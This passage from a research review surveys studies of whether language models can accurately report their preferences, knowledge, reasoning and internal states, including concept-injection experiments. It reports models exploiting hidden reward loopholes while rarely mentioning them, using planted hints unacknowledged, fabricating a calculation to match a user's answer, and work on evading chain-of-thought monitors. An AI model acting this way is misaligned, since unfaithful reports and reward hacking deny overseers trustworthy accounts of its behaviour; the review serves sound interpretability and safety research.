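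These scores only estimate what each part does, so the researchers also kept the parts that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and tested the model on the other task. Unfaithful models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as faithful ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is good evidence that the faithful models' choices and reports had a common cause.

This method has the great advantage that nobody has to understand the report or know whether it is true, so it could in principle be used on claims that no one can check against behaviour, such as what a model would do in a very rare situation. At present it is not nearly reliable enough for this. The scores of the two groups overlap, so the method can distinguish groups of models but not judge a single one. A faithful model with a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator",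 which gives the right answer through an unrelated process. A report could also come from the same parts of the model as the choice and still be wrong, for example if the model reversed the sign of a preference.

Another weakness of the comparison is that every faithful model was built on the later version and every unfaithful model on the early one, so some other difference between the two versions might explain part of the gap. The researchers partly addressed this by looking only at the early version, which reported some characters' preferences better than others. Similarity and faithfulness were still related across the 100 characters, but the correlation was only 0.20, barely distinguishable from zero.

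Both this study and the one by Plunkett and colleagues used preferences that consist of five numbers, and told the model which five attributes to report on. This format could not capture a preference for high ceilings only in large rooms, or a goal about something the researchers had not thought to list. In the hidden-objective audit, the team that could only talk to the model faced this second problem.

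### Stated values and concrete choices

Companies also give models values during training, such as honesty and respect for privacy, and models readily describe these when asked. In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), Gu, Wang and Han compared the principles that models give in answer to general questions (their stated preferences) with the pattern of their decisions in detailed scenarios (their revealed preferences). For example, they asked a model whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then told it that it controlled a trolley and asked whether to switch tracks. They found that stated and revealed preferences often diverged.

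Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the trolley was just another hypothetical, and that the model had no reason to believe the choice was real. In their own experiments, 20 models had to carry out the task they chose. The models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. A model can avoid these questions without ever lying, so we couldn't predict this habit from its statement that it values honesty.

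Even in hypothetical cases, the measured gap between the values models state and the values their choices favor depends heavily on which answers the researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values for 24 models in two ways. For the stated ranking, the models compared pairs of abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy. For the revealed ranking, the researchers counted which values the models' choices favored in 3,000 dilemmas.

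When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side every time, its rankings from abstract comparisons and from dilemmas had a correlation of about 0.2. The researchers then let it answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the abstract comparisons and left those answers out of the ranking. This excluded choices the model had made only when forced to, and the correlation rose to about 0.7. When the researchers allowed the same neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few definite choices remained to rank.

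A low correlation in a forced-choice study may therefore mean that the model has no settled preference between many of the values, rather than that it misdescribes its preferences. It may have to work out an answer on the spot, like the woman choosing between a cousin who is healthy but lonely and one who is ill but has friends around.

Mahajan and colleagues also showed each model its own stated ranking before giving it the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and it consistently moved Claude models' choices further away.

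Other studies of values also give mixed results. In *STONIC* (2026), the values a model endorsed in isolation predicted its later choices between conflicting values in 10 model versions. Another 7 failed at least one of the study's criteria, and 18 did not produce enough usable data to judge. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that ten models' declared values aligned only weakly with their decisions in 3,000 everyday dilemmas. The models decided almost identically, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. When models from different companies all make the same choices, those choices may reflect what almost anyone would consider sensible in those dilemmas more than any one model's priorities.

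Models can also be very consistent in choosing between hypothetical outcomes even when those outcomes have little influence on what they do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a utility ranking to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes, in areas such as animals and government policy. The rankings correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices that weren't used to fit them. But Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences to improve their performance, with no reliable effect.

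### The reasons for a decision

Medical decisions allow a more precise test, because the preference can be expressed as a ratio. Suppose a model has to diagnose a patient as ill or healthy, and reports that missing an illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm. It should then diagnose illness whenever the probability it assigns to illness is above 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 per cent. If it does so only above 25 per cent, its report is wrong, because its decisions fit a ratio of 3 rather than 10.

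Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, made this comparison for heart disease, diabetes, fever and infant crying, and also let the models defer a decision. All the models they tested, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, struggled both to describe the costs that best explained their own decisions and to follow costs that the researchers gave them. The difficulty may therefore lie partly in connecting a cost ratio with a series of decisions, whether the ratio is the model's own or one it was given.

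Because different combinations of beliefs and utilities can explain the same choice, Yamin and colleagues needed to know what probability the model assigned to each illness. They asked it in a separate conversation and used the answer to infer its utilities. Their measure of the model's preferences therefore depends on its self-reported beliefs. They got similar results when they asked for the probability in other ways, which makes a simple effect of wording less likely, but the models could still have acted on probabilities that differed from all their answers.

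In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and name the attribute that had mattered most. The researchers estimated the weight of each attribute from 400 such problems and tested these weights on 100 others. The weights predicted 80 per cent of the models' choices, but the models named the attribute with the most influence according to the weights only 61 per cent of the time. This figure ranged from 37 per cent for GPT-5-nano on software without reasoning to 85 per cent for GPT-5-mini on policies with reasoning.

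Some of these matches would have occurred by chance, because a sensible answer has to be an attribute on which the chosen option is better, and there were often only one or two of those. The models also named the attribute in the same line as their choice, so they could have picked one that made the choice look reasonable. But the estimated weights are averages over many problems, and when two attributes matter almost equally, a model may be right to name the one with the second-highest estimated weight. The models were at least not naming attributes at random, since they named packaging in fewer than 1 per cent of cases when the researchers replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging.

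## What language models can report about their knowledge and reasoning

An agent that described itself fully would report its world-model as well as its goals. Nobody can check a person's report against a copy of their world-model. A language model's report is easier to check because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of each word in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. These probabilities show what the model expects of language, the part of the world it learns about most directly.

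### Judging sentences and predicting them

If a model can introspect on its knowledge of language, its answers to questions about language should match its own probabilities better than another model's. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in a feature that makes one grammatical and the other not. A pair might be "The key to the cabinets is on the table" and "The key to the cabinets are on the table".

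They measured each model's preference between the sentences S₁ and S₂ in two ways. The direct measure is

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P is the probability the model gives to a sentence. A model that makes S₁ 20 times as probable as S₂ scores 3.0. For the second measure, the researchers asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each one was acceptable, and recorded how probable the model made each answer. They put every either-or question twice, with the sentences in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first. If a model's answers favour S₁ by 9 to 1 in one order and by 3 to 2 in the other, the logarithms of these odds are 2.2 and 0.4, and the model scores their average, 1.3.

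The models usually picked the grammatical sentence by both measures, but the two measures agreed only weakly. Song and colleagues then compared each model's stated judgements with the probabilities of all 21 models, including its own. They used the 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5 per cent of the models disagreed with the rest, because pairs that every model gets right provide little information.

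A model might predict its own probabilities better than a very different model's without introspecting, because its predictions would fit any model similar to it. Song and colleagues therefore included models that differ only in the random seed used to train them. An introspective model should predict its own probabilities better than those of a model that differs only in its seed.

The models' judgements predicted their own probabilities no better than they predicted those of their twins or of other models in the same family, and only slightly better than those of unrelated models. The correlation between a model's judgements and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. After the researchers adjusted for how similar any two models' probabilities were, the models predicted their own probabilities slightly worse than expected.

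Grammar might be an unusually abstract thing to introspect on, so Song and colleagues also asked the models which of two words better continued a text. The texts included Wikipedia articles, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The last two have no right continuation, so a model's answers and its probabilities couldn't agree simply because both were correct. The researchers again found no sign that models had special access to their own probabilities.

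This should have been an easy test of access to a world-model, because the language models had to report only what their model of language predicts, not the latent variables behind those predictions. They seem to produce sentences with one body of knowledge and talk about them with another, like the people who could run the sugar factory but not answer questions about it. Song and colleagues warn, however, that failing to find introspection does not rule it out, and that larger or closed models might do better.

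Probabilities are also an imperfect record of what a model knows about grammar. People often say "The key to the cabinets are" because the nearest noun is plural, so a model that predicts people's speech well should give this mistake a fairly high probability. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) argues that a sentence's probability depends on its message as well as its grammar, and that comparing two sentences isolates the grammar only if their messages are similar enough. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), Wang, Qiu and colleagues looked for a separate record of grammar in models' activations. They damaged ordinary sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a linear probe to tell the damaged sentences from the originals. The probe detected real grammatical errors better than the models' probabilities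 did, and its scores correlated only weakly with those probabilities. A model that based its judgements on this record would have some access to its own knowledge of grammar, but it could still fail Song and colleagues' test.

Understanding a sentence may also draw on different knowledge from producing one. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) suggests that asking a model questions tests the knowledge it uses to understand sentences, while measuring the probabilities it assigns to them tests the knowledge it uses to produce them. He had 17 models choose between sentences that differ only in stress. If Mary gave one book to her teacher, one to her friend and nothing to anyone else, then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Small models' probabilities favoured the right sentence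 more often than their answers did. When asked, the largest Gemma 4 model chose correctly up to 95 per cent of the time, far more often than its probabilities favoured the right sentence.

Pasternak attributes this to models rarely emphasising words unprompted, which makes all sentences with emphasis improbable and comparisons of their probabilities less informative. When he marked the stress with random symbols, which models are even less likely to produce, accuracy fell more for probabilities than for direct choices between the two sentences. A model's judgements might therefore accurately reflect how it interprets sentences without matching how it writes them, though Pasternak did not test this.

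### What an outsider could learn as cheaply

Song, Mahowald and Hu, with Harvey Lederman, later made the comparison with outsiders part of their definition of introspection. They require introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They limit the outsider's computation because someone with enough computing power might be able to work out almost anything about a model from its activations.

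Sampling temperature is an example of what the definition rules out. At each step, the network gives every possible next word a score z. The probability of choosing a word is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If one word scores 2 higher than another, it is about 55 times as likely to be chosen at a temperature of 0.5, 7 times as likely at 1, and less than 3 times as likely at 2. The temperature is applied after the network has computed the scores, so the model can learn about it only from the words it has already produced.

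When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one, and it sometimes confused the setting with body temperature. It did better when they first asked it for a sentence about elephants. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and concluded that its temperature was low, while at a high setting, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love and concluded that it was high. Comșa and Shanahan count such indirect reports as introspection because, on some accounts, people also learn about their own minds by applying the theory they use to understand others.

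Song and colleagues tested four newer models at 21 temperature settings from 0 to 2. The models' judgments of the temperature followed the style of sentence the researchers had requested, not the temperature itself. Even on sentences written at clearly low or high temperatures, the models did no better than guessing. The models' reports therefore failed even Comșa and Shanahan's lighter standard, which requires a report to be accurate.

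A model could in principle judge its own temperature better than an outsider, because a high temperature makes it produce words it had scored low. Another model, with different scores, would find this harder to notice. The models apparently did not use this clue. But temperature is set outside the network, so their failure to detect it is only weak evidence about whether they can report something the network does compute, such as how likely an answer is to be right.

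### Knowing what one does not know

Suppose an AI system reads the cousin's letters and reports to the family, with 90 per cent confidence, that she is ill. The family can rely on this figure if the system is well calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right. Researchers often measure calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model gives 100 answers at 90 per cent confidence and gets 70 right, and gives another 100 at 60 per cent and gets 60 right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, so its calibration error is 0.1.

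Good calibration does not require much self-knowledge. A model that gets 80 per cent of questions right could report 80 per cent confidence in every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but those reports would not help anyone find its mistakes. Researchers therefore also check whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that their largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and could usefully estimate whether an answer they had proposed was true. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of question, although the models were less well calibrated on these. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed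 that the model was well calibrated before the company trained it to be a helpful assistant, and much less so afterwards.

None of this shows that a model has better information about its own ignorance than an outsider could get. The same questions tend to be hard for most models, so an outsider could often predict which ones a model will get wrong. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to predict which questions it would answer correctly, and trained a Qwen model of similar size to make the same predictions about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6 per cent of the time and Qwen's 78.2 per cent. When the models could also see the answers, Qwen was better at judging both models' answers, probably because it had more knowledge of the subjects.

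Xiao and colleagues found that a record of past performance was more useful than self-knowledge for judging whether an answer is right. They trained a small Qwen model on the right and wrong answers of eight models, then had it judge the answers of a ninth, Qwen3-32B. The small model's calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.07 for Qwen3-32B's confidence in its own answers. Human forecasters also improve by tracking their past predictions, but a language model does not normally have such a record.

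Comparisons with outsiders may hide some of a model's self-knowledge. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masked by Consensus* that two models usually get the same questions right, so signs that one will succeed also predict success for the other. They trained probes to predict a model's success from its own activations and from other models' activations. Across all the questions, the model's own activations had little or no advantage. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations were about 5 per cent better for factual questions but no better for mathematics. This makes sense if success on factual questions depends on what a particular model remembers, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends mostly on the problem.

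This comparison may be unfair to the outside probe. If the probe relies on signals of the other model's success, those signals will mislead it whenever the two models disagree. But that could happen only if the other model's activations contained information about its own success, which would be the same kind of privileged information. The more important limit is that Ashuach and colleagues measured what a probe could read, not what the models could say. Both their study and Xiao and colleagues' used open models much weaker than the best current ones.

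Models are sometimes falsely confident because they mistake familiarity for knowledge. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found components in Claude 3.5 Haiku that make it decline to answer by default, and others that switch these off when it recognises a name. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model confidently named a famous paper that he did not write. It had apparently recognised his name without knowing what he had written. People also sometimes judge what they will remember by how familiar it seems, according to evidence cited by Singh and colleagues.

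### Describing how one reached an answer

The same study by Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its method with the method it had used. The researchers replaced parts of the model with an approximation whose components are easier to interpret and traced how these components influenced one another. They then checked their findings by changing activations in the original model.

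To add 36 and 59, the model followed two paths at once. One computed an approximate sum, near 92. The other computed the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it got this answer, the model said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

This is a correct way to add, but the model did not use it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but learned to do arithmetic separately, by practicing predicting the right answers. The model may also have taken the question as a request to justify the answer, as a schoolteacher might mean it. In that case its reply was reasonable, but still not a description of how the model adds. Such direct comparisons remain rare, partly because the method gave the researchers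 a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

An explanation can be useful even if nobody can compare it with the underlying computation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether models' explanations help an observer predict what they will do next. For example, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

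(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions were right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the explanation would remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error and score 30 per cent. The study's 18 models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 11 and 37 per cent.

Any sensible explanation might help in this way, regardless of its source. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Part of this advantage may come from reasoning the models wrote before answering, but not in the case of the Gemma 3 models, which do not produce such reasoning.

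Outsiders' explanations still provided about nine tenths of the benefit. This partly supports Nisbett and Wilson's view that a stranger who shares a person's common-sense theories can explain that person's behaviour about as well as the person can. The models appear to have a little knowledge of their own decisions that outsiders lack.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of the models' explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and explained this by a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Explanations were least helpful for moral dilemmas like this one, with an average score of 6 per cent, and most helpful for diagnosing diabetes, at 43 per cent.

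### Hints that models use without mentioning

Researchers can also plant a reason and check whether the model mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint made the model switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. The rates fell to 20 and 29 per cent for hints that would have been improper to use, such as those from unauthorised access to the answers.

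In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks that contained a hidden way to earn reward without solving the problem. The models learned to exploit it more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six tasks their reasoning mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

Models that reason in writing still acknowledge hints more often than other models do. James Chua and Owain Evans found in 2025 that DeepSeek R1 acknowledged the influence of a professor's opinion 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Chen and colleagues' figure for R1 was 39 per cent, and the difference shows how much the rate depends on which hints and questions researchers choose.

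*Looking Inward* (2024) found that models predicted their own behavior better than other models did, but the models had no such advantage in predicting when a hint or a follow-up question would change their answer.

Newer models are harder to test in this way. Mayne and colleagues note that planted hints sway these models less often, which leaves researchers with fewer cases to study. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's safety tests, that it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". A model that resists crude hints is not necessarily more open about the influences that do affect it.

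### Reasoning that helps produce the answer

Reasoning that a language model writes before its answer can affect the answer, unlike an explanation it writes afterwards. The model does a limited amount of computation for each word and reads back what it has written before producing the next one, so it can store intermediate results in the text. To multiply 36 by 24, it might write 144 and 720 and then add them. This resembles the thinking aloud that Ericsson and Simon studied, except that a person could usually have done the same thinking silently. Whether a model reasons before it replies also affects which of its self-descriptions can be true. Comșa and Shanahan note that Gemini's claim to have adjusted its elephant poem until it felt right might make sense for a model that reasons first, but the model they used did not.

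Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. If someone changed 720 to 730 and the model then answered 874, the written figure must have been part of the calculation. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by cutting models' reasoning short or inserting mistakes. How much the final answers depended on the reasoning varied greatly from task to task.

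This helps to explain why models don't mention the hints they use. Using a professor's opinion takes no working out, so a model can do it without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), made the hints more complicated, so that the models had to reason in writing to use them. An observer reading that reasoning could then usually see what the models were doing. Written reasoning is therefore most informative about problems that a model cannot solve without it, and much less so about quick judgements and biases.

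A model's written reasoning can contribute to its answer even when it is inaccurate about how the model arrived at a step. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of a large number, multiply it by 5 and round down, and told it that the user had got 4. The model could not calculate the cosine without a tool. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied this by 5, and answered 4. The researchers analysed its activations and found that it had worked backwards from the user's 4 to find a cosine that would fit. The model still used the 0.8 to reach its answer, so changing that number would probably have changed the answer.

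## Whether language models can detect their own internal states

A model's account of its own computation is hard to check because researchers first have to work out what the model did. In experiments that Anthropic published in October 2025, Lindsey avoided this problem by putting a known state into a model and asking whether the model noticed. The model could not have got the answer from its training data or the prompt, since neither revealed whether he had changed anything.

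### Adding a concept to a model's activations

Lindsey calls the technique concept injection. To isolate the concept of bread, he gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer just before it replied. He then subtracted the average activations from the same prompt with 100 other words in place of "bread". The result was a vector, a list of numbers that represents what is distinctive about bread. He made vectors for 50 words this way.

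Next he gave the model a prompt explaining that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half of the trials. The prompt then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, Lindsey changed the activations h at one layer to

h′ = h + αv

where v is the concept's vector and α is the strength of the injection. He did this from just before the question until the end of the answer. He tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and layers throughout the network. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, and very strong injections made the answers incoherent.

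Another model graded the answers. To succeed, the tested model had to answer coherently, claim to detect a thought, and name the right concept. It failed if it mentioned bread before claiming to have noticed something, because it could have worked out the concept from its own words.

This rule reflects Lindsey's four criteria for introspective awareness. A model's report of its state must be accurate and grounded. It must also meet a criterion he calls internality, which requires the state to influence the report inside the network and not through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must represent the state as one of its own internal states, and not just act on an impulse to say "bread".

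The yes-or-no part of the question, whether the model detects an injection, is therefore the important one. A vector for bread can easily make a model say "bread", but there is no obvious reason it would make the model say it had received an injection. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett warned in 2025 that an intervention can cause an accurate report by a route that bypasses the state being reported.

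### One success in five

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models that Lindsey tested, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the publicly released Claude models never claimed to detect one. Lindsey ran only 50 trials for each setting and chose the best setting afterwards, so 20 per cent may be slightly too high. But a model with a false-alarm rate above about 3 per cent would probably have raised at least one false alarm in 100 trials, so guessing cannot explain the successes.

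An injection might make a model say yes to anything. Lindsey checked this with 20 questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in yes answers. A model might also claim to detect a thought because doing so lets it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. Lindsey therefore told Opus 4.1 that it could talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still detected 18 per cent of injections.

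The result depended on what Lindsey injected and how he asked. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 in 100. When he asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the injection itself.

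Even a successful answer can be partly invented. After Lindsey injected a vector made from text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 linked the thought to loudness or shouting and called it "overly intense". The experiment confirms that the model detected the injection and roughly identified the concept, but it gives no reason to believe the remark about intensity.

### Words the model meant to say

Lindsey also tested what models report about their intentions, which are closer to goals than passing thoughts are. He asked a model which word came to mind when it read a certain sentence, then replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident.

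He then repeated the test but added the bread vector to the model's activations while it read the sentence. The model was now more likely to accept "bread" as its own answer, and it made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the vector after the answer had no such effect. The model apparently used its earlier activations, not just whether the word suited the sentence, to judge whether it had intended the word.

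People in the choice-blindness experiments also defended a choice they had not made, but the experimenters had swapped the photograph and left the person's memory alone. Lindsey instead altered the model's record of what it had been about to say. The model's claim that it meant to say "bread" was based on that record, but it was still wrong about what the model would have said without his interference.

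In two further experiments, Lindsey tested whether models could keep a thought separate from the text they were reading or writing. When he injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence, every model could both repeat the sentence and name the concept more often than chance. When he told models to think about aquariums while copying out a sentence, their activations resembled the aquarium vector more than when he told them not to, though the resemblance was above its normal level in both cases. Lindsey accepts that this kind of control may not require introspection.

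In the test of intentions, the most effective layer was just over halfway through Opus 4.1, and the layer that had worked best for detecting thoughts was ineffective. Lindsey therefore suspects that models have several narrow mechanisms for particular kinds of report. He found no evidence that models have a general ability to answer questions about their own states.

### Noticing without naming

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. They counted noticing an injection separately from naming the concept, and excluded incoherent answers. The first two rows of the table give the rates at the best layer, averaged over several injection strengths.

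| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed an injection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The first row is not comparable with Lindsey's 20 per cent, because his models also had to name the concept. Few trials omitted the injection, so the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10 per cent for Qwen and 6 per cent for Llama.

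When the models guessed the injected concept wrongly, they named common, concrete and pleasant things, above all apples. Qwen produces that word readily in general, giving "apple" a probability of 97 per cent when asked to name a word. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it, such as "cake" for bread. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On their account, a model names the right concept only because the injection makes it more likely to talk about that concept.

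Two further experiments support this separation. In the first, the researchers made the model answer the explanation of the experiment with "Bread." instead of "Ok." before they injected the bread vector. This raised correct naming by up to 18 percentage points but noticing by at most 11. In the second, they stopped the injection before the model began its answer, and naming fell much more than noticing did.

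Lederman and Mahowald compare their models to the people in Nisbett and Wilson's account, who invent explanations for responses whose causes they cannot observe. A woman who feels uneasy about a letter and blames the handwriting is in a similar position. Her unease gives her family a reason to look into the letter, but her explanation is not a reliable guide to where to start.

Some of the models' yes answers, including some of the 53.9 per cent, probably reflect a general tendency to answer yes. At one of the settings that worked best, Qwen answered yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection into another model as one into itself. Lederman and Mahowald still found a real effect at the layers where Qwen gave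 these answers less often than it reported its own injections.

### Why the usual answer is no

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how injecting a concept leads to a model's answer, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. When they injected 500 concepts at a middle layer, the model detected about 39 per cent of the injections and gave no false alarms.

Macar and colleagues traced this to a two-stage mechanism. Just after the injected layer, hundreds of thousands of components, which they call evidence carriers, each respond to a shift of the activations in a particular direction. Some respond to a subject, such as geology when the injected concept is granite, and others to interjections and abrupt transitions in informal writing. Later layers contain "gates", which push the model towards answering no and are most active when nothing has been injected.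 The evidence carriers suppress the gates, and with enough suppression the model answers yes.

Resetting the 200 most important gates to their normal activity reduced detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent, even though the concept was still in the activations. Copying the gates' activity from injection trials into ordinary trials made the model falsely report an injection up to 25 per cent of the time. Naming the concept relied on largely different components, in later layers, which fits what Lederman and Mahowald found.

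A simpler explanation would be that some concept vectors happen to point in the direction that makes the model say yes. If so, the model could not detect both a vector and its exact opposite. Macar and colleagues tested this by subtracting one easily detected concept vector from another and injecting both the difference and its opposite. The model detected both in 23 per cent of pairs.

Lindsey had wondered why training would produce such a mechanism, since nobody injects concepts during training. Macar and colleagues tested successive versions of OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers publish its intermediate stages. They found that the mechanism appears during preference training, which teaches a model to make the better of two answers more probable and the worse one less probable. Before this stage, the model claimed to detect injections more often when there were none than when there were real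 ones. Afterwards, it gave almost no false alarms and detected a modest share of real injections. Training on the better answers alone did not have this effect, but training on preference pairs about any single subject did. Nobody yet knows why comparing answers about unrelated subjects helps a model notice changes to its activations.

Other parts of training seem to hide the ability. Companies often train models to deny having thoughts, and earlier research found a single direction in activations that controls refusals. Macar and colleagues removed this direction from Gemma and tested the model with weaker injections.

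| | Ordinary model | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed an injection | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Noticed it and named the concept | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| False alarms | 0% | 7.3% |

False alarms rose far less than correct detections, so the change did more than make the model say yes more often. But the model got no better at identifying concepts. Both versions named the right concept for about four out of ten of the injections they detected.

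Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector to improve the model's reports, and added it to the activations on every trial. On 100 concepts not used in training, it raised detection by 75 percentage points and successful naming by 55, with no false alarms. They think the vector mostly makes the model more likely to report what it already detects, because the same layers remained important. But they trained the vector on correct answers to this same question, so it may also have taught the model part of the task.

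A model that answers no when asked whether it detects an injection may still contain clear signs of one. Lederman and Mahowald examined such trials and found that the middle layers often favoured yes over no 10 to 1,000 times as much as on trials without an injection, before later layers reversed this. In another 2026 study, Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues raised a Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent by adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt.

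### Pointing to the change

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether models could tell where a concept had been injected. Each prompt listed ten labelled words, and the researchers either injected a concept at one of them or did nothing. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". A general bias towards saying yes would not help it choose among ten labels. The researchers scored only the first word of its answer, so it could not draw on anything it had already written.

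The three models, which had between 4 and 12 billion parameters, found the right word 54, 44 and 66 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing a position. They did worse than chance when the researchers injected random vectors of the same size. But Zou and colleagues had first selected the 300 concepts that each model located best, so these figures do not show how well the models locate a typical concept. On trials without an injection, the Llama model correctly answered "none" between 13 and 97 per cent of the time, depending on which labels it saw and in what order.

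Zou and colleagues found two groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. The 32 "gate" heads affected whether the model reported any change, and the one or two "router" heads affected which word it chose. They tested this by combining activity from different trials. When the gate heads' activity matched an injection at, say, the third word and the router heads' activity matched one at the seventh, the models chose the seventh about 38 to 40 per cent of the time and the third at most 5 per cent.

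Macar and colleagues also found one mechanism for deciding whether to report a change and another for saying what it was. But their gates were not attention heads, and no single head mattered much in their experiment. The difference may come from the tasks. A model that has to point to one word must carry information from that word to the end of the prompt, whereas Lindsey's procedure, which Macar and colleagues followed, keeps injecting the concept right up to the answer. If so, each study describes how models solve one particular task, which would fit Lindsey's suspicion that models have no general mechanism for introspection.

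### Labels that the input gives away

Li Ji-An and colleagues tested introspection without injecting anything. They showed a Llama model descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and used a probe to place its activations for each description on one side or the other of a dividing line. They then gave the model a list of these descriptions, each labeled with its side, and asked it to label new ones. It did much better than chance, which seemed to show that it could monitor its own activations.

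Singh and colleagues object that the model may have been classifying the sentences. The researchers had trained the probe to separate ethical from unethical actions, so a model that recognised unethical actions could get the labels right without any information about its activations. Singh and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on randomly shuffled labels. The new probe still divided the activations into two groups, but the groups didn't correspond to anything in the sentences, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common label.

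In another version of the test, the labels came from the main patterns of variation in the activations, not from ethical categories. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier given only the network's representation of each word before any layer had processed it could predict these labels as well as the model did.

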